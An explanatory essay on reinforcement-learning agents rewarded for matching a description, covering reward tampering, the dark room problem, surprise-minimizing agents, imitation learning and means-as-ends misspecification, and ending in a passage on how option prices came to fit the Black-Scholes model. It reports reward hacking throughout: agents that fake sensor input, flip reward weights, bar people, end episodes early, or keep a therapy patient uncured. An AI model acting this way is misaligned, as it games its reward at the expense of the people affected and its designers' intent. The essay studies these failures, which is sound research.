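# Rewards for matching a description, and agents that change the world to fit it

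## What it means to reward an agent for matching a description

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. The designer defines the task by deciding what increases the reward. One common choice is to describe how things should be and base the reward on how closely the world matches that description. The program can then earn more by behaving as the description says. If the description also covers other people and things, the program can earn more by changing them until they fit. People sometimes make the world fit a description without meaning to. For example, option prices moved closer to those given by the Black-Scholes pricing model after traders began to use it.

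### Agents, rewards and templates

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, sets out the standard vocabulary. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each step of their interaction, the environment is in some state, meaning everything about its condition that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the total reward over time, even if that means giving up some reward now.

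Sutton and Barto define the environment more broadly than most people would. It includes anything the agent cannot change at will, so a robot's motors, joints and sensors all belong to it, and little more than the decision-making is left in the agent. A squeaking wheel on the robot and a talkative stranger across the room are therefore both parts of the environment, and the vocabulary has no separate words for them. The computation of the reward also lies outside the agent, because it defines the task and so must be beyond the agent's power to change arbitrarily. This is a rule for setting up a problem on paper, and the builder of a real machine has to make sure it holds.

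A reward for matching a description needs two further terms. The template is the description of a target state, or of a distribution of states, that serves as the standard of comparison. The match score is the number that says how closely the observed world resembles the template, and here it is the agent's reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, gives the general form. In the strictest version the reward is 1 if the state *s* equals the goal *g* and 0 otherwise. A graded version replaces equality with similarity. If the state arrives as an image and the goal is a sentence, neural networks can turn each into a list of numbers, φ(*s*) for the image and ψ(*g*) for the sentence, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between the two:

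$$\text{sim}(s,g)=\frac{\phi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)}{\lVert\phi(s)\rVert\,\lVert\psi(g)\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge.

In an early demonstration, *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid using rewards from CLIP, a model that had learned to match images with captions. For kneeling, the reward was the similarity CLIP computed between a picture of the simulation and the sentence "a humanoid robot kneeling". Nobody had to program the positions of the knees or hips. The humanoid learned five of the eight poses they tried, including kneeling and the splits, with a 100% success rate as judged by a human rater. It managed hands on hips 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg.

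The picture in that experiment is a record, meaning the measurement or log that supplies the match score, as distinct from the state it represents. Rocamonde and colleagues also tested a standard exercise in which a small car has to reach the top of a hill. They could not train an agent to do it with the usual bare line drawing of the scene. When they redrew the car and the hill with realistic textures, the agent succeeded every time under most settings of their method. Changing the record made the difference even though the task was the same, because CLIP interpreted the realistic pictures more accurately.

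Murphy also points out that an agent usually sees only a partial or noisy observation of the state, so one image of a door may fit many places in a building. A record such as a log can likewise be consistent with several quite different worlds, and the match score will be the same in all of them.

The score depends on the description as well as on the world. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used this in *RoboReward* to create examples of failure for training reward models, since collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes. They kept each video but changed the instruction, so that a success at one task became a failure at another. They then had 22 vision-language models, which take in images and text, score 2,831 recordings of real robots from 1 to 5 for progress on the stated task. No model did well across all the tasks. In simulation, they found that more accurate reward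 models tended to train better-performing policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

A score should depend on the task and not on how the task is worded, but *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) showed that rewording the same task often changes the score. The study paired 2,390 recordings of real robots with 21,673 paraphrases of the instructions, and counted how often one recording received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave such contradictory scores to 15% of recordings when the paraphrases only swapped in synonyms, and to 30% when they rewrote an action as a goal state or the reverse. Two models that Lee and colleagues had trained on scored robot recordings were much more consistent, with contradictory scores on 9% and 11% of recordings under the same action and goal-state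 rewrites.

Rewriting an instruction as a description of a state matters for more than robustness. "Place the radish in the pink bowl" names an action for the robot, while "The radish is in the pink bowl" names a state and leaves open who put the radish there. Jeung and colleagues treat such pairs as equivalent, which is reasonable for a robot alone at a table. If other people are in the room, one of them could put the radish in the bowl, making the description true without the robot having followed the instruction.

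### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) draws a distinction that helps clarify what a template is for. A man goes round town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. If the shopper's list says "butter" and he has bought margarine, changing his list to "margarine" would not correct the mistake. If the detective has written "butter" and the basket holds margarine, the detective's list is wrong. As Michael Thompson sums it up in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998), the detective removes a mismatch by altering his list and the shopper by altering the contents of his basket.

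Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit. A belief or a report should fit the world as it is, whereas the world has to change to fit a desire or an order.

A reward for matching a description involves both directions of fit. The template works like the shopper's list, since the agent's job is to change the world where it doesn't match. The record works like the detective's list, so if it disagrees with the world, the record needs correcting. An agent can make the record match the template without doing its job, either by removing from the template what it hasn't done or by falsifying the record to show that it has done it.

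The list carried by Anscombe's shopper covers only his own basket. Suppose it described what every customer in the shop was carrying. He could then buy his own butter, but he could also move goods in and out of other people's baskets. Either way, he would be changing the world to fit the list, which is the correct direction for a shopping list. Direction of fit therefore distinguishes honest matching from cheating by changing the list, but not a shopper who fills only his own basket from one who rearranges everybody's.

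### The reading room

Suppose a library has a robot that moves books on a trolley, and the robot is rewarded for matching the template "the reading room is silent". The room is open for 600 minutes a day. A microphone logs the loudness of each minute, and a minute counts as silent if it stays below a set level. The log is the record, and the share of minutes that count as silent is the match score, which is the robot's reward.

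On an ordinary day 180 minutes are noisy. The trolley causes 60 of them and visitors cause the other 120, with no overlap. That leaves 420 silent minutes out of 600, so the robot starts at 70%. Here are its options:

| What the robot does | Minutes of real silence | Match score |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 420 | 70% |
| Moves quietly | 480 | 80% |
| Bars visitors | 540 | 90% |
| Moves quietly and bars visitors | 600 | 100% |
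| Muffles the microphone | 420 | 100% |
| Raises the level that counts as silent | 420 | 100% |

Moving quietly raises the score by changing the robot's own conduct, which is called conforming. Barring visitors raises it by changing something else that the template describes, which is called forcing the world to conform. "Forcing" here includes gentle methods, such as talking the visitors into going home. Muffling the microphone changes the record, and raising the permitted level changes the template.

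The last two have their own literature. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) models both in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The intended reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In one version, two floor tiles hold the weights for diamonds and rocks, and the agent can flip a weight between −1 and +1 by standing on its tile. The best plan for an ordinary reward-maximising agent is to set both weights to +1 and collect everything. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, as if by taping pictures to its camera lens. Its best plan is then to fill its view with fakes and walk to the goal area. The paper also describes a hypothetical self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination, and stops driving.

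Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the input from another problem, in which the reward function gives some states more reward than the designer intended and the agent goes to those states. They leave side effects for later work. Barring visitors belongs with these other problems. The microphone works, "silent" means what it meant the day before, and the log correctly shows that the room was quiet for 540 minutes. A tamper-proof microphone would prevent muffling but wouldn't stop the agent from barring visitors, which is a good practical reason to treat the problems separately. The subject here is forcing the world to fit the description. Changes to the record or the template matter only where someone might mistake them for this.

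Some cases fall on the border between corrupting a record and forcing the world to match a description. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state in order to generate more "likes". If the task is to serve useful content, the likes are a record of how useful it was, and an algorithm that does this corrupts the record by changing people. If the designer's description were instead "users press like", the same behavior would force the world to match it, and the record would be accurate. Which case this is depends on what the designer was trying to measure, and the designer may never have decided that.

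### Which changes the reward was meant to buy

Changing the world is not in itself a fault in an agent. One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that earns a reward for each empty drink can it collects in an office. If it left the office unchanged, it would earn nothing and be useless. In the library, the staff might be delighted if the robot shut a door on visitors chatting in the corridor, and they might tolerate it shushing people. They would presumably object if it locked the entrance. All three actions count as forcing the world to conform, and each silent minute adds the same 1/600 to the score however the robot achieved it.

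Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example of chess, the designer should reward only winning, because an agent rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. On this view, the library's mistake was to reward silence when it wanted a room where people can read.

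That seems partly right. An empty room would score poorly against a template that mentioned readers. But the robot could still fill the room with silent readers by admitting only people who never speak, or by frightening the others into keeping quiet, and the staff would then object to its method. The staff care partly about how the robot gets the result, which a description of the finished state can't capture. Designers have tried scoring the agent's conduct instead, or penalizing it for its effects on everything else. Either way, someone still has to decide whether closing the corridor door was part of the job, and whether locking the entrance was.

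## Why a score on states pays for changing the world

The library robot gets the same reward for a silent minute however the silence came about. A short derivation shows that any reward computed from states alone has this property.

### Two terms in one derivative

Let θ stand for the adjustable settings of the agent's policy, *c* for the agent's own conduct, and *w* for everything else the template describes. The settings determine the conduct, and through it they may also affect the surroundings. If *J* is the expected match score, the chain rule of calculus splits the effect of a small change in θ into two parts:

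$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial c}\,\frac{dc}{d\theta}}_{\text{conforming}}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial w}\,\frac{dw}{d\theta}}_{\text{forcing}}$$

In the reading room, let *c* be the noisy minutes that come from the trolley and *w* those that come from visitors, so that *J* = 1 − (*c* + *w*)/600. Both partial derivatives equal −1/600, so a noisy minute from either source lowers *J* by the same amount. But the robot can remove at most 60 minutes from *c* and 120 from *w*, so it can raise *J* more by reducing the visitors' noise. The forcing term disappears only if the robot cannot affect that noise (*dw*/*d*θ = 0) or the template leaves it out (∂*J*/∂*w* = 0).

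The reward gives the learner the sum of the two terms and never the terms separately. A cleverer reward on states would not help. Write *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*) for the share of time that policy π spends in state *s*, and *R*(*s*) for the reward there. Then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,R(s)$$

and two policies that spend the same share of time in every state get the same score, whatever *R* is. If the library added an open entrance to the template, the robot would lose points even when the caretaker locked up for a public holiday, because the score depends on the door and not on who turned the key. A state that included a full history of who did what would get round this, but the template would then describe conduct as well as results. Whether a particular learner discovers the forcing term is a further question, which depends on its training.

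### Matching a distribution

Perfect silence may be more than a library wants. Suppose the template says that 90% of minutes should be silent and 10% noisy. The usual measure of how far an observed distribution *p* lies from a target *q* is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

For each state, this takes the logarithm of how many times more often the state occurs than it should, then averages the logarithms, weighting each by how often its state actually occurs. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An ordinary day, with 70% silence, gives 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.1) = 0.154 nats.

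| What the robot does | Silence | KL divergence from the target | Average log-probability under the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 70% | 0.154 | −0.765 |
| Moves quietly | 80% | 0.044 | −0.545 |
| Bars visitors | 90% | 0 | −0.325 |
| Moves quietly and bars visitors | 100% | 0.105 | −0.105 |

If the reward is the negative of the divergence, the robot can match the template perfectly by barring visitors and changing nothing else, because the trolley's 60 noisy minutes make up exactly the 10% of noise in the template. If it then started moving quietly, its reward would fall by 0.105 nats. The robot could also reach 90% quiet by moving quietly and persuading the visitors to make half as much noise. The staff would surely prefer this, but the divergence is zero either way.

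The last column scores the same four days differently. It averages the logarithm of the probability that the target gives to each minute, and it is highest when every minute is of the likeliest kind. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call maximizing this quantity an evidence objective and minimizing the KL divergence a divergence objective. The two differ by the entropy of *p*, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are:

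$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=-H(p)-\mathbb{E}_p[\ln q]$$

A divergence objective therefore rewards variety as well as likely outcomes. When Millidge and colleagues gave both objectives a target with two humps, the evidence objective produced a sharp spike at the higher hump, while the divergence objective reproduced the whole curve almost exactly. They suggest this could explain a habit called probability matching. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another pays off 10%, people often choose the worse one about a tenth of the time, although always choosing the better one would earn more.

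Whether the robot stops at 90% silence or goes on to 100% depends on its objective. Under both objectives, barring visitors scores higher than moving quietly.

### One objective for beliefs and actions

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, put an agent's beliefs and its actions under a single divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big]$$

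Here *x* is everything the agent senses, *z* is its internal variables, such as its beliefs about what caused those sensations, and φ is whatever the agent can adjust. The target τ is both the model the agent uses to interpret what it senses and a specification of which sensations it prefers, so it serves as both the detective's list and the shopper's list in Anscombe's example. The agent can't change past sensations, so it can reduce their mismatch with the target only by revising *z*. This is perception, which fits beliefs to the world. The agent can also act to bring future sensations closer to the target, which fits the world to its beliefs.

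If the agent cannot influence what it senses, as when it learns from a stored dataset, the formula reduces to variational inference, a standard method for fitting a model to data. When the agent's actions affect the data, the same formula rewards it for changing the world it senses. Hafner and colleagues warn against assuming that future inputs the agent can influence already follow the target, because the agent would then have no reason to intervene.

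This division between perception and action differs from the one between conforming and forcing. A robot that quiets its trolley and a robot that locks out visitors both act to change what they will hear. The framework explains why one objective can drive both learning and intervention, but it gives no reason to prefer one intervention to the other. The framework is purely conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments.

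An ordinary reward *r*(*x*) can be expressed as a target distribution proportional to exp(*r*(*x*)). Minimizing the divergence from this target maximizes the expected reward plus the entropy of the inputs. Maximizing expected reward alone requires a target that cancels the entropy term. The framework therefore also covers rewards that were not designed as descriptions.

### Surprise and the dark room

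An agent's own predictions can serve as the template. Surprise, in the technical sense, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave to what it then observed. An agent that minimizes surprise is therefore rewarded when the world turns out as it predicted. The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, describes living things as roughly this kind of agent. *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), an early statement of the principle, describes agents that sample the world so that it conforms to their expectations.

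The standard objection is that such an agent should find a dark, silent room and stay there. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone make this objection to predictive processing, the theory that the mind's basic aim is to minimize prediction error. They argue that hunger wouldn't drive the agent out, because hunger in a dark room is predictable. They also point to an ambiguity in the theory. If I predict that I'm drinking a glass of water but I'm not, I can remove the error by drinking or by dropping the prediction, and dropping it is usually less work.

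Friston's side answers that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, *H*[*S*], from their entropy given its model, *H*[*S*|*m*]. People's models lead them to expect to be fed, watered and out in the world, so a dark room would surprise them. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat might feel at home there.

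Sun and Firestone grant that this gets the agent out of the room, but worry that it can explain any behavior. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will, then they also dance because they predict that they will. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that an agent acts to fulfil the predictions it holds with high confidence (high "precision", in their terms) and revises the others. A child who thinks of herself as a math whiz and then does badly may become less confident in that prediction, which then stops working as a goal and becomes an ordinary belief. Seth, Millidge and colleagues add in *Curious Inferences* (2020) that an agent minimizing surprise over the long term should explore now, because what it learns will improve its later predictions.

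In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone accept that exploration can justify leaving a dark room, but ask how long a future this assumes, and why a dying patient would take one last exciting trip. They then imagine the room with an IV drip and a thermostat, so that every bodily expectation is met, and doubt that anyone would stay. Their best counterexample is a pessimist who expects a stock-market crash. Such a person doesn't usually try to cause one, yet an agent that acts to fulfil its predictions apparently should. They argue that calling the useful predictions "optimistic" doesn't help, because an outcome counts as optimistic only if somebody wants it. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) defends the free energy principle but also rejects that use of the word, because an agent whose model specified dark rooms would be just as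 "optimistic" in seeking them out.

The psychological dispute remains open. For someone building a machine, the reply that surprise depends on the model is correct, but it leaves them to decide what the machine will expect. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) applies the objection to AI agents with internal rewards, for which the dark room is whichever state gives the most reward. Its example is an agent rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes. It seems such an agent would do well to keep a supply of dirty clothes.

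### An agent that minimizes surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents with this kind of reward and no other. At each step the agent earns the log-probability of the new state under a model of the states it has already visited in that episode:

$$r(s_t)=\log p_{\theta_{t-1}}(s_t)$$

The program then adds the new state to the model, so the template is built from the agent's own history and changes as it plays. In a version of Tetris with a board of 4 by 10 squares, the model records how often a block has occupied each square. The agent sees the model's parameters as well as the board, so it can learn to give up reward now to make later states more familiar.

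Berseth and colleagues chose unstable environments, in which disorder grows if the agent does nothing useful. Tetris pieces pile up, monsters throw fireballs in the shooting game Doom, and a simulated humanoid slides towards a cliff. After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never lost, matching an agent rewarded directly for not losing. Agents rewarded for novelty made ever more varied piles of blocks and got worse. The humanoid learned to brace itself at the cliff's edge, while novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off. In a maze with pursuing enemies, the agent learned to tolerate early surprises while searching for the door to a safe room, but only after the researchers added a bonus for exploring.

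Agents raised their match scores both by avoiding things and by removing them, and the reward did not distinguish between the two. In Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs and also to shoot the enemies who threw them. In the arcade game Carnival, the agent reduced the number of moving objects on the screen.

Some agents also found something close to the dark room, and the researchers had to change the games to prevent it. Some Doom agents got themselves killed as soon as possible, since a new episode put them back near the familiar starting state, so the researchers made the player invulnerable during training. Some Tetris agents quickly stacked their pieces in one tower, which ended the game while the board was still orderly. The researchers then made a lost game clear the board without ending the episode, so the agents had to learn to clear rows. The impressive Tetris score therefore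 depends partly on the researchers having removed an easier way to avoid surprise.

In another experiment, the researchers started the Tetris model with a picture of a board they wanted, either a box or a checkerboard, and the agent arranged the falling pieces to resemble it. Berseth and colleagues call this a basic form of imitation, since the agent sees an example of the result but not the moves that produced it. The agent has no body on the board, so it can match the picture only by rearranging its surroundings.

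Later work has mostly combined surprise with other objectives. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the SMiRL reward, with a weight of about 0.12, to a reward for managing energy use. In simulation, consumption was steadier than with the energy reward alone. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that prefers transitions its model considers certain. With that preference alone, the agent would stay in the region it predicts best, so a scaling parameter lets it favor actions likely to improve the model instead.

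### Copying actions and matching states

Much of the work on matching distributions comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from recordings of an expert. Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, copies actions. Given recorded states *s*<sub>k</sub> and the expert's actions *a*<sub>k</sub>, it looks for the policy that makes those actions most probable:

$$\max_\pi \sum_k \log \pi(a_k\mid s_k)$$

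The states in this formula come from the recording, so the agent can't change them and the forcing term is zero. A cloned policy may still change its surroundings. If the expert locks doors, for example, the policy will learn to lock them too. But it gains nothing by changing its surroundings in ways the expert didn't.

*Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) explains that a cloned policy cannot learn how to recover from a state the expert never visited, because the recordings contain no example. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) describes how this gets worse. An unfamiliar state leads to a mistake, which leads to a less familiar state, and eventually the agent leaves the expert's path altogether.

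Distribution matching avoids this by comparing what the agent encounters as it acts to what the expert encountered. Adversarial imitation does so with a classifier that estimates the probability *h* that a state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward is log *h* − log(1 − *h*), so it is rewarded for being mistaken for the expert. State-marginal matching ignores actions and compares only how often each state occurs.

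*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) found that matching the distribution of states contributed most to adversarial imitation methods' advantage over behavioral cloning when demonstrations were scarce. The researchers also taught simulated arms a range of pushing behaviors from hand-written state distributions, with no expert and no other reward. State matching, which accounts for much of these methods' success, also rewards agents for changing their surroundings.

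Suppose a librarian demonstrates the trolley round in a week when nobody visits. The trolley is noisy for 60 minutes a day, so the recordings are 90% silent. The robot copies every push exactly, but then the visitors return with their 120 minutes of noise a day. The robot's actions still match the librarian's perfectly, so a score on actions gives it no reason to lock the door. But if it is scored on how often the room is silent, it is 0.154 nats from the librarian, and it can reduce that to zero by locking the visitors out.

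Matching states and actions together falls somewhere between. The librarian never locked the door, so locking it counts against the robot, but how much depends on the divergence. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) showed in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* that different imitation methods amount to minimizing different divergences. They favor the KL divergence in the direction used above, with the agent's distribution first, because cloning and the adversarial method GAIL often blend two good ways of doing a task into a bad one. With this KL divergence, an action the expert never took carries an infinite penalty in theory. GAIL corresponds to the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Under that divergence, locking the door for one minute in 600 would add a penalty of about 0.0006 nats, but would remove a mismatch of at least 0.032 nats because the effects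 last all day.

### Rewarding a means as an end

Silence in the library was meant to let people read. A template often describes a step like this towards a goal, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves that even a small reward for the step can make an agent abandon the goal.

The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each step it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, where it collects a large reward *M* before returning to the common state. With *M* = 100 and ε = 0.01, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 a step.

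Suppose the designer's reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 5 instead of −1, as credit for progress. Under this reward, a full round earns about 1.03 a step and staying in the intermediate state earns 5, so the best policy is to stay there forever. That policy's true reward is −1 a step, the worst possible.

Marklund and colleagues define the mistake generally. The value *V*\* of a state measures the future reward it leads to under the best policy, above the average. A mistaken reward *r̂* conflates reward with value if, after rescaling, it is a mixture (1 − β)*r* + β*V*\* with β > 0. In their example, for any fixed positive minimum β, the best policy under *r̂* is the worst one under *r* when *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

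The mistake can also occur when a program learns the reward from human choices. People comparing two short clips tend to prefer the one that ends with better prospects, but the standard method assumes they compare the total reward within each clip. If people choose this way, the clips are single steps from the same starting state, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward equals *V*\* plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

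The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect problems whenever an agent can only rarely reach the real goal but can hold or repeat a useful intermediate state. In a 2018 experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with a learned reward had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts with patients resisting a compulsion for about a minute, then works up to longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient leaves and brings in no more reward, the best policy may be to repeat the first exercise forever. The therapist would then keep the patient in the state that earns reward instead of curing them. Marklund and colleagues expect the provider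 to notice and fix this fault, but the therapist might then settle on another intermediate goal that needed its own fix.

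## How option prices came to fit the Black-Scholes model

Designers rewarded the agents described so far for getting close to a target. The options traders of the 1970s traded for profit, and nobody paid them to make prices match a model. But many used the Black-Scholes model to decide what to buy and sell, and over a few years prices on the Chicago options exchange moved towards the model's. In *An Equation and its Worlds*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2003) argues from interviews with many of the people involved that traders' use of the model was part of the reason. If so, this is a case of performativity, in which using a model or prediction affects the thing it describes.

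### What a call option is worth

A call option gives its holder the right to buy a stock at a set price (the strike price) on or before a set date (the expiration). A put option gives the right to sell. If a call has a strike price of $100 and the stock trades at $120 on the last day, the holder can buy the stock for $100 and sell it for $120, so the call is worth $20. If the stock trades at $90 that day, the call is worth nothing. Valuing the call a year earlier is harder, because nobody knows where the stock will finish.

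An option's price depends heavily on the stock's volatility, which is how much the stock price fluctuates, measured as the yearly standard deviation of the stock's returns. Higher volatility makes a call more valuable because the holder gains more from a large rise but loses no more from a large fall than from a small one.

In the late 1950s Case Sprenkle, a graduate student at Yale, derived a formula for the expected value of a call option at expiry. The formula also required knowing how fast investors expected the stock to rise and how much they minded risk, and he could not infer either from market prices. Other economists had much the same problem in the 1960s.

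Some traders worked without a theory. The mathematician Edward Thorp and the economist Sheen Kassouf traded warrants, which are call options that a company issues on its own stock. They sold overpriced warrants short, borrowing them to sell and buying them back later to return. They also hedged by buying the stock, so that gains on one position would offset losses on the other. If a warrant's price moved by a third as much as the stock's, they bought one share for every three warrants they sold, and a small move in the stock left them with little gain or loss.

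Thorp and Kassouf were using the hedge for arbitrage, or trading that exploits price discrepancies for a profit with little or no risk. Fischer Black, a consultant, and Myron Scholes, a young finance researcher at MIT, arrived at the same hedge, but they wanted to find the price that would leave no such profit to make.

### The replicating portfolio

Let *x* be the stock price, *w* the price of a call on it, *t* the time, σ the volatility and *r* the riskless interest rate, which is what a borrower certain to repay would pay. The argument then runs as follows for a trader who sells one call:

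1. When the stock moves by a small amount, the call moves by that amount times ∂*w*/∂*x*, which traders call its delta. The trader buys delta shares, so gains on the shares roughly cancel losses on the call, and the reverse.
2. The shares minus the call are worth *x* ∂*w*/∂*x* − *w*. Over a short time *dt*, this value changes by −(∂*w*/∂*t* + ½σ²*x*² ∂²*w*/∂*x*²)*dt*. The direction in which the stock moved has dropped out.
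3. A position without risk should earn exactly *r*. If it earned more, people could borrow at *r*, take the position and collect a certain profit, and they would keep doing so until prices changed.
4. Setting the change in step 2 equal to interest at rate *r* on the position's value gives the Black-Scholes equation:

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial t}=rw-rx\frac{\partial w}{\partial x}-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2x^2\frac{\partial^2 w}{\partial x^2}$$

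The Black-Scholes formula doesn't include the stock's expected return, which earlier researchers had been unable to deal with. So two traders who disagree about whether a stock will rise can still agree on the price of a call, provided they agree on the stock's volatility.

Black and Scholes first defended step 2 by arguing that investors could remove the risk left by the hedge if they held many different assets. Robert Merton, another economist at MIT, showed that a trader who adjusted the number of shares continuously would have no risk left. Black still preferred the original argument in 1989, because even tiny trading costs make continuous adjustment impossible.

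To solve the equation they took Sprenkle's formula, assumed the stock would grow at the riskless rate, and discounted the result back to the present at the same rate. They could then check by differentiation that it worked. The formula in Black and Scholes (1973), *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities*, for a call with strike price *c* and time *T* left to run, is

$$w=x\,N(d_1)-c\,e^{-rT}N(d_2)$$

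$$d_1=\frac{\ln(x/c)+(r+\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}},\qquad d_2=d_1-\sigma\sqrt{T}$$

Here *N*(*d*) is the probability that a quantity following the standard bell curve falls below *d*. The formula applies to a stock that pays no dividends.

Suppose a stock trades at $100, and a call on it has a strike price of $100 and one year to run. The interest rate is 5% and the volatility is 20%. Then *d*<sub>1</sub> is 0.35 and *d*<sub>2</sub> is 0.15, so *N*(*d*<sub>1</sub>) is 0.637 and *N*(*d*<sub>2</sub>) is 0.560. The call is worth $63.68 − $53.23 = $10.45. The two terms also show how to hedge the call: the trader buys 0.637 of a share for $63.68 and borrows $53.23 towards the cost. This replicating portfolio costs $10.45, and a trader who keeps adjusting it will end up with the same payoff as the call. If somebody offers $12 for the call, the trader can sell it, buy the portfolio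 and keep $1.55.

The hedge isn't perfect from one day to the next. If the stock rises by $1, the seller gains 64 cents on the shares and loses 65 cents on the call. If it falls by $1, the seller loses 64 cents on the shares and gains 63 cents on the call. Either way, the seller is a cent worse off. A typical daily move in this stock is about $1.26, which costs the seller 1.5 cents. But the call loses about 2.5 cents of value a day as its expiration approaches, which the seller gains. One cent of that pays the interest on the loan, and the other 1.5 cents cover the loss from the stock's movements.

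If the stock's volatility turned out to be 30%, its daily moves would be larger and a seller who had charged $10.45 would lose money. The formula's price at that volatility is $14.23. In *The Black-Scholes paper*, a retrospective written fifty years later, Neuberger argues that the original paper's real contribution was to show that a trader can replicate an option exactly if the future variability of the stock's price is known. Nobody knows that variability in advance.

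Traders can also run the formula backwards to find an option's implied volatility, which is the volatility that produces its market price. If the call in this example sells for $14.23, its implied volatility is 30%. Options on the same stock with the same expiration should all have the same implied volatility, since they depend on the fluctuations of one stock over the same period.

### The market the model assumes

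The replicating portfolio works only for someone who can trade constantly, borrow freely and pay no fees. Black and Scholes listed these "ideal conditions" in their paper. Few of them held in the United States in 1973:

| Assumption | Conditions in 1973 |
|---|---|
| Buying and selling the stock or the option costs nothing | Commissions were high |
| Investors can borrow any fraction of a security's price at the riskless rate | The Federal Reserve's Regulation T barred investors from buying stock entirely on credit, and loans cost more than the riskless rate |
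| Short selling carries no penalty | The law restricted it, and the lenders of the stock held the proceeds and kept most or all of the interest |
| The stock price follows a lognormal random walk in continuous time | Extreme price changes happened much more often than this implies |

In a lognormal random walk, each proportional change in the price is independent of earlier ones, and the logarithm of the price at any later time follows a bell curve. The price can never fall below zero.

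The first three assumptions concern rules and charges, which regulators, exchanges and brokers can alter. The fourth concerns how stock prices behave.

### Fifteen years of tests

Before 1973, options on American stocks were traded in a small, informal market in New York. Researchers could usually get only the prices that brokers quoted, which might differ from the prices people paid. But one of Scholes's students got access to a broker's diaries for 1966 to 1969, which recorded every option contract written for the broker's customers. In *The Valuation of Option Contracts and a Test of Market Efficiency* (1972), Black and Scholes compared the prices in the diaries with the model's and found only an approximate fit. Sellers generally got more than the model's price, and the size of the error varied systematically with the stock's volatility. Black and Scholes also concluded that trading costs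 were too high for anyone to profit from the discrepancies.

The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened on April 26, 1973, shortly before the paper with the formula came out. Dan Galai, another of Scholes's students, found that the exchange's early prices deviated more from the formula than the New York prices Black and Scholes had studied.

MacKenzie's chapter in *Do Economists Make Markets?* (MacKenzie, Muniesa and Siu, 2007) gives an account of the opening day from Mathew Gladstein, a trader at the securities firm Donaldson, Lufkin and Jenrette. Gladstein had arranged for Scholes and Merton to supply him with theoretical prices. He found calls selling for 30–40% more than the model's values and phoned Scholes to say, "Your model is a joke." Scholes conferred with Merton and replied that the model was right. Gladstein then asked his firm for more money to trade with.

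A gap like that is hard to interpret. In the example above, $14.23 is 36% more than $10.45, but it is also the model's price for someone who expects a volatility of 30% rather than 20%. Traders might have been mispricing options in 1973, or they might have expected a more volatile year than Scholes and Merton did.

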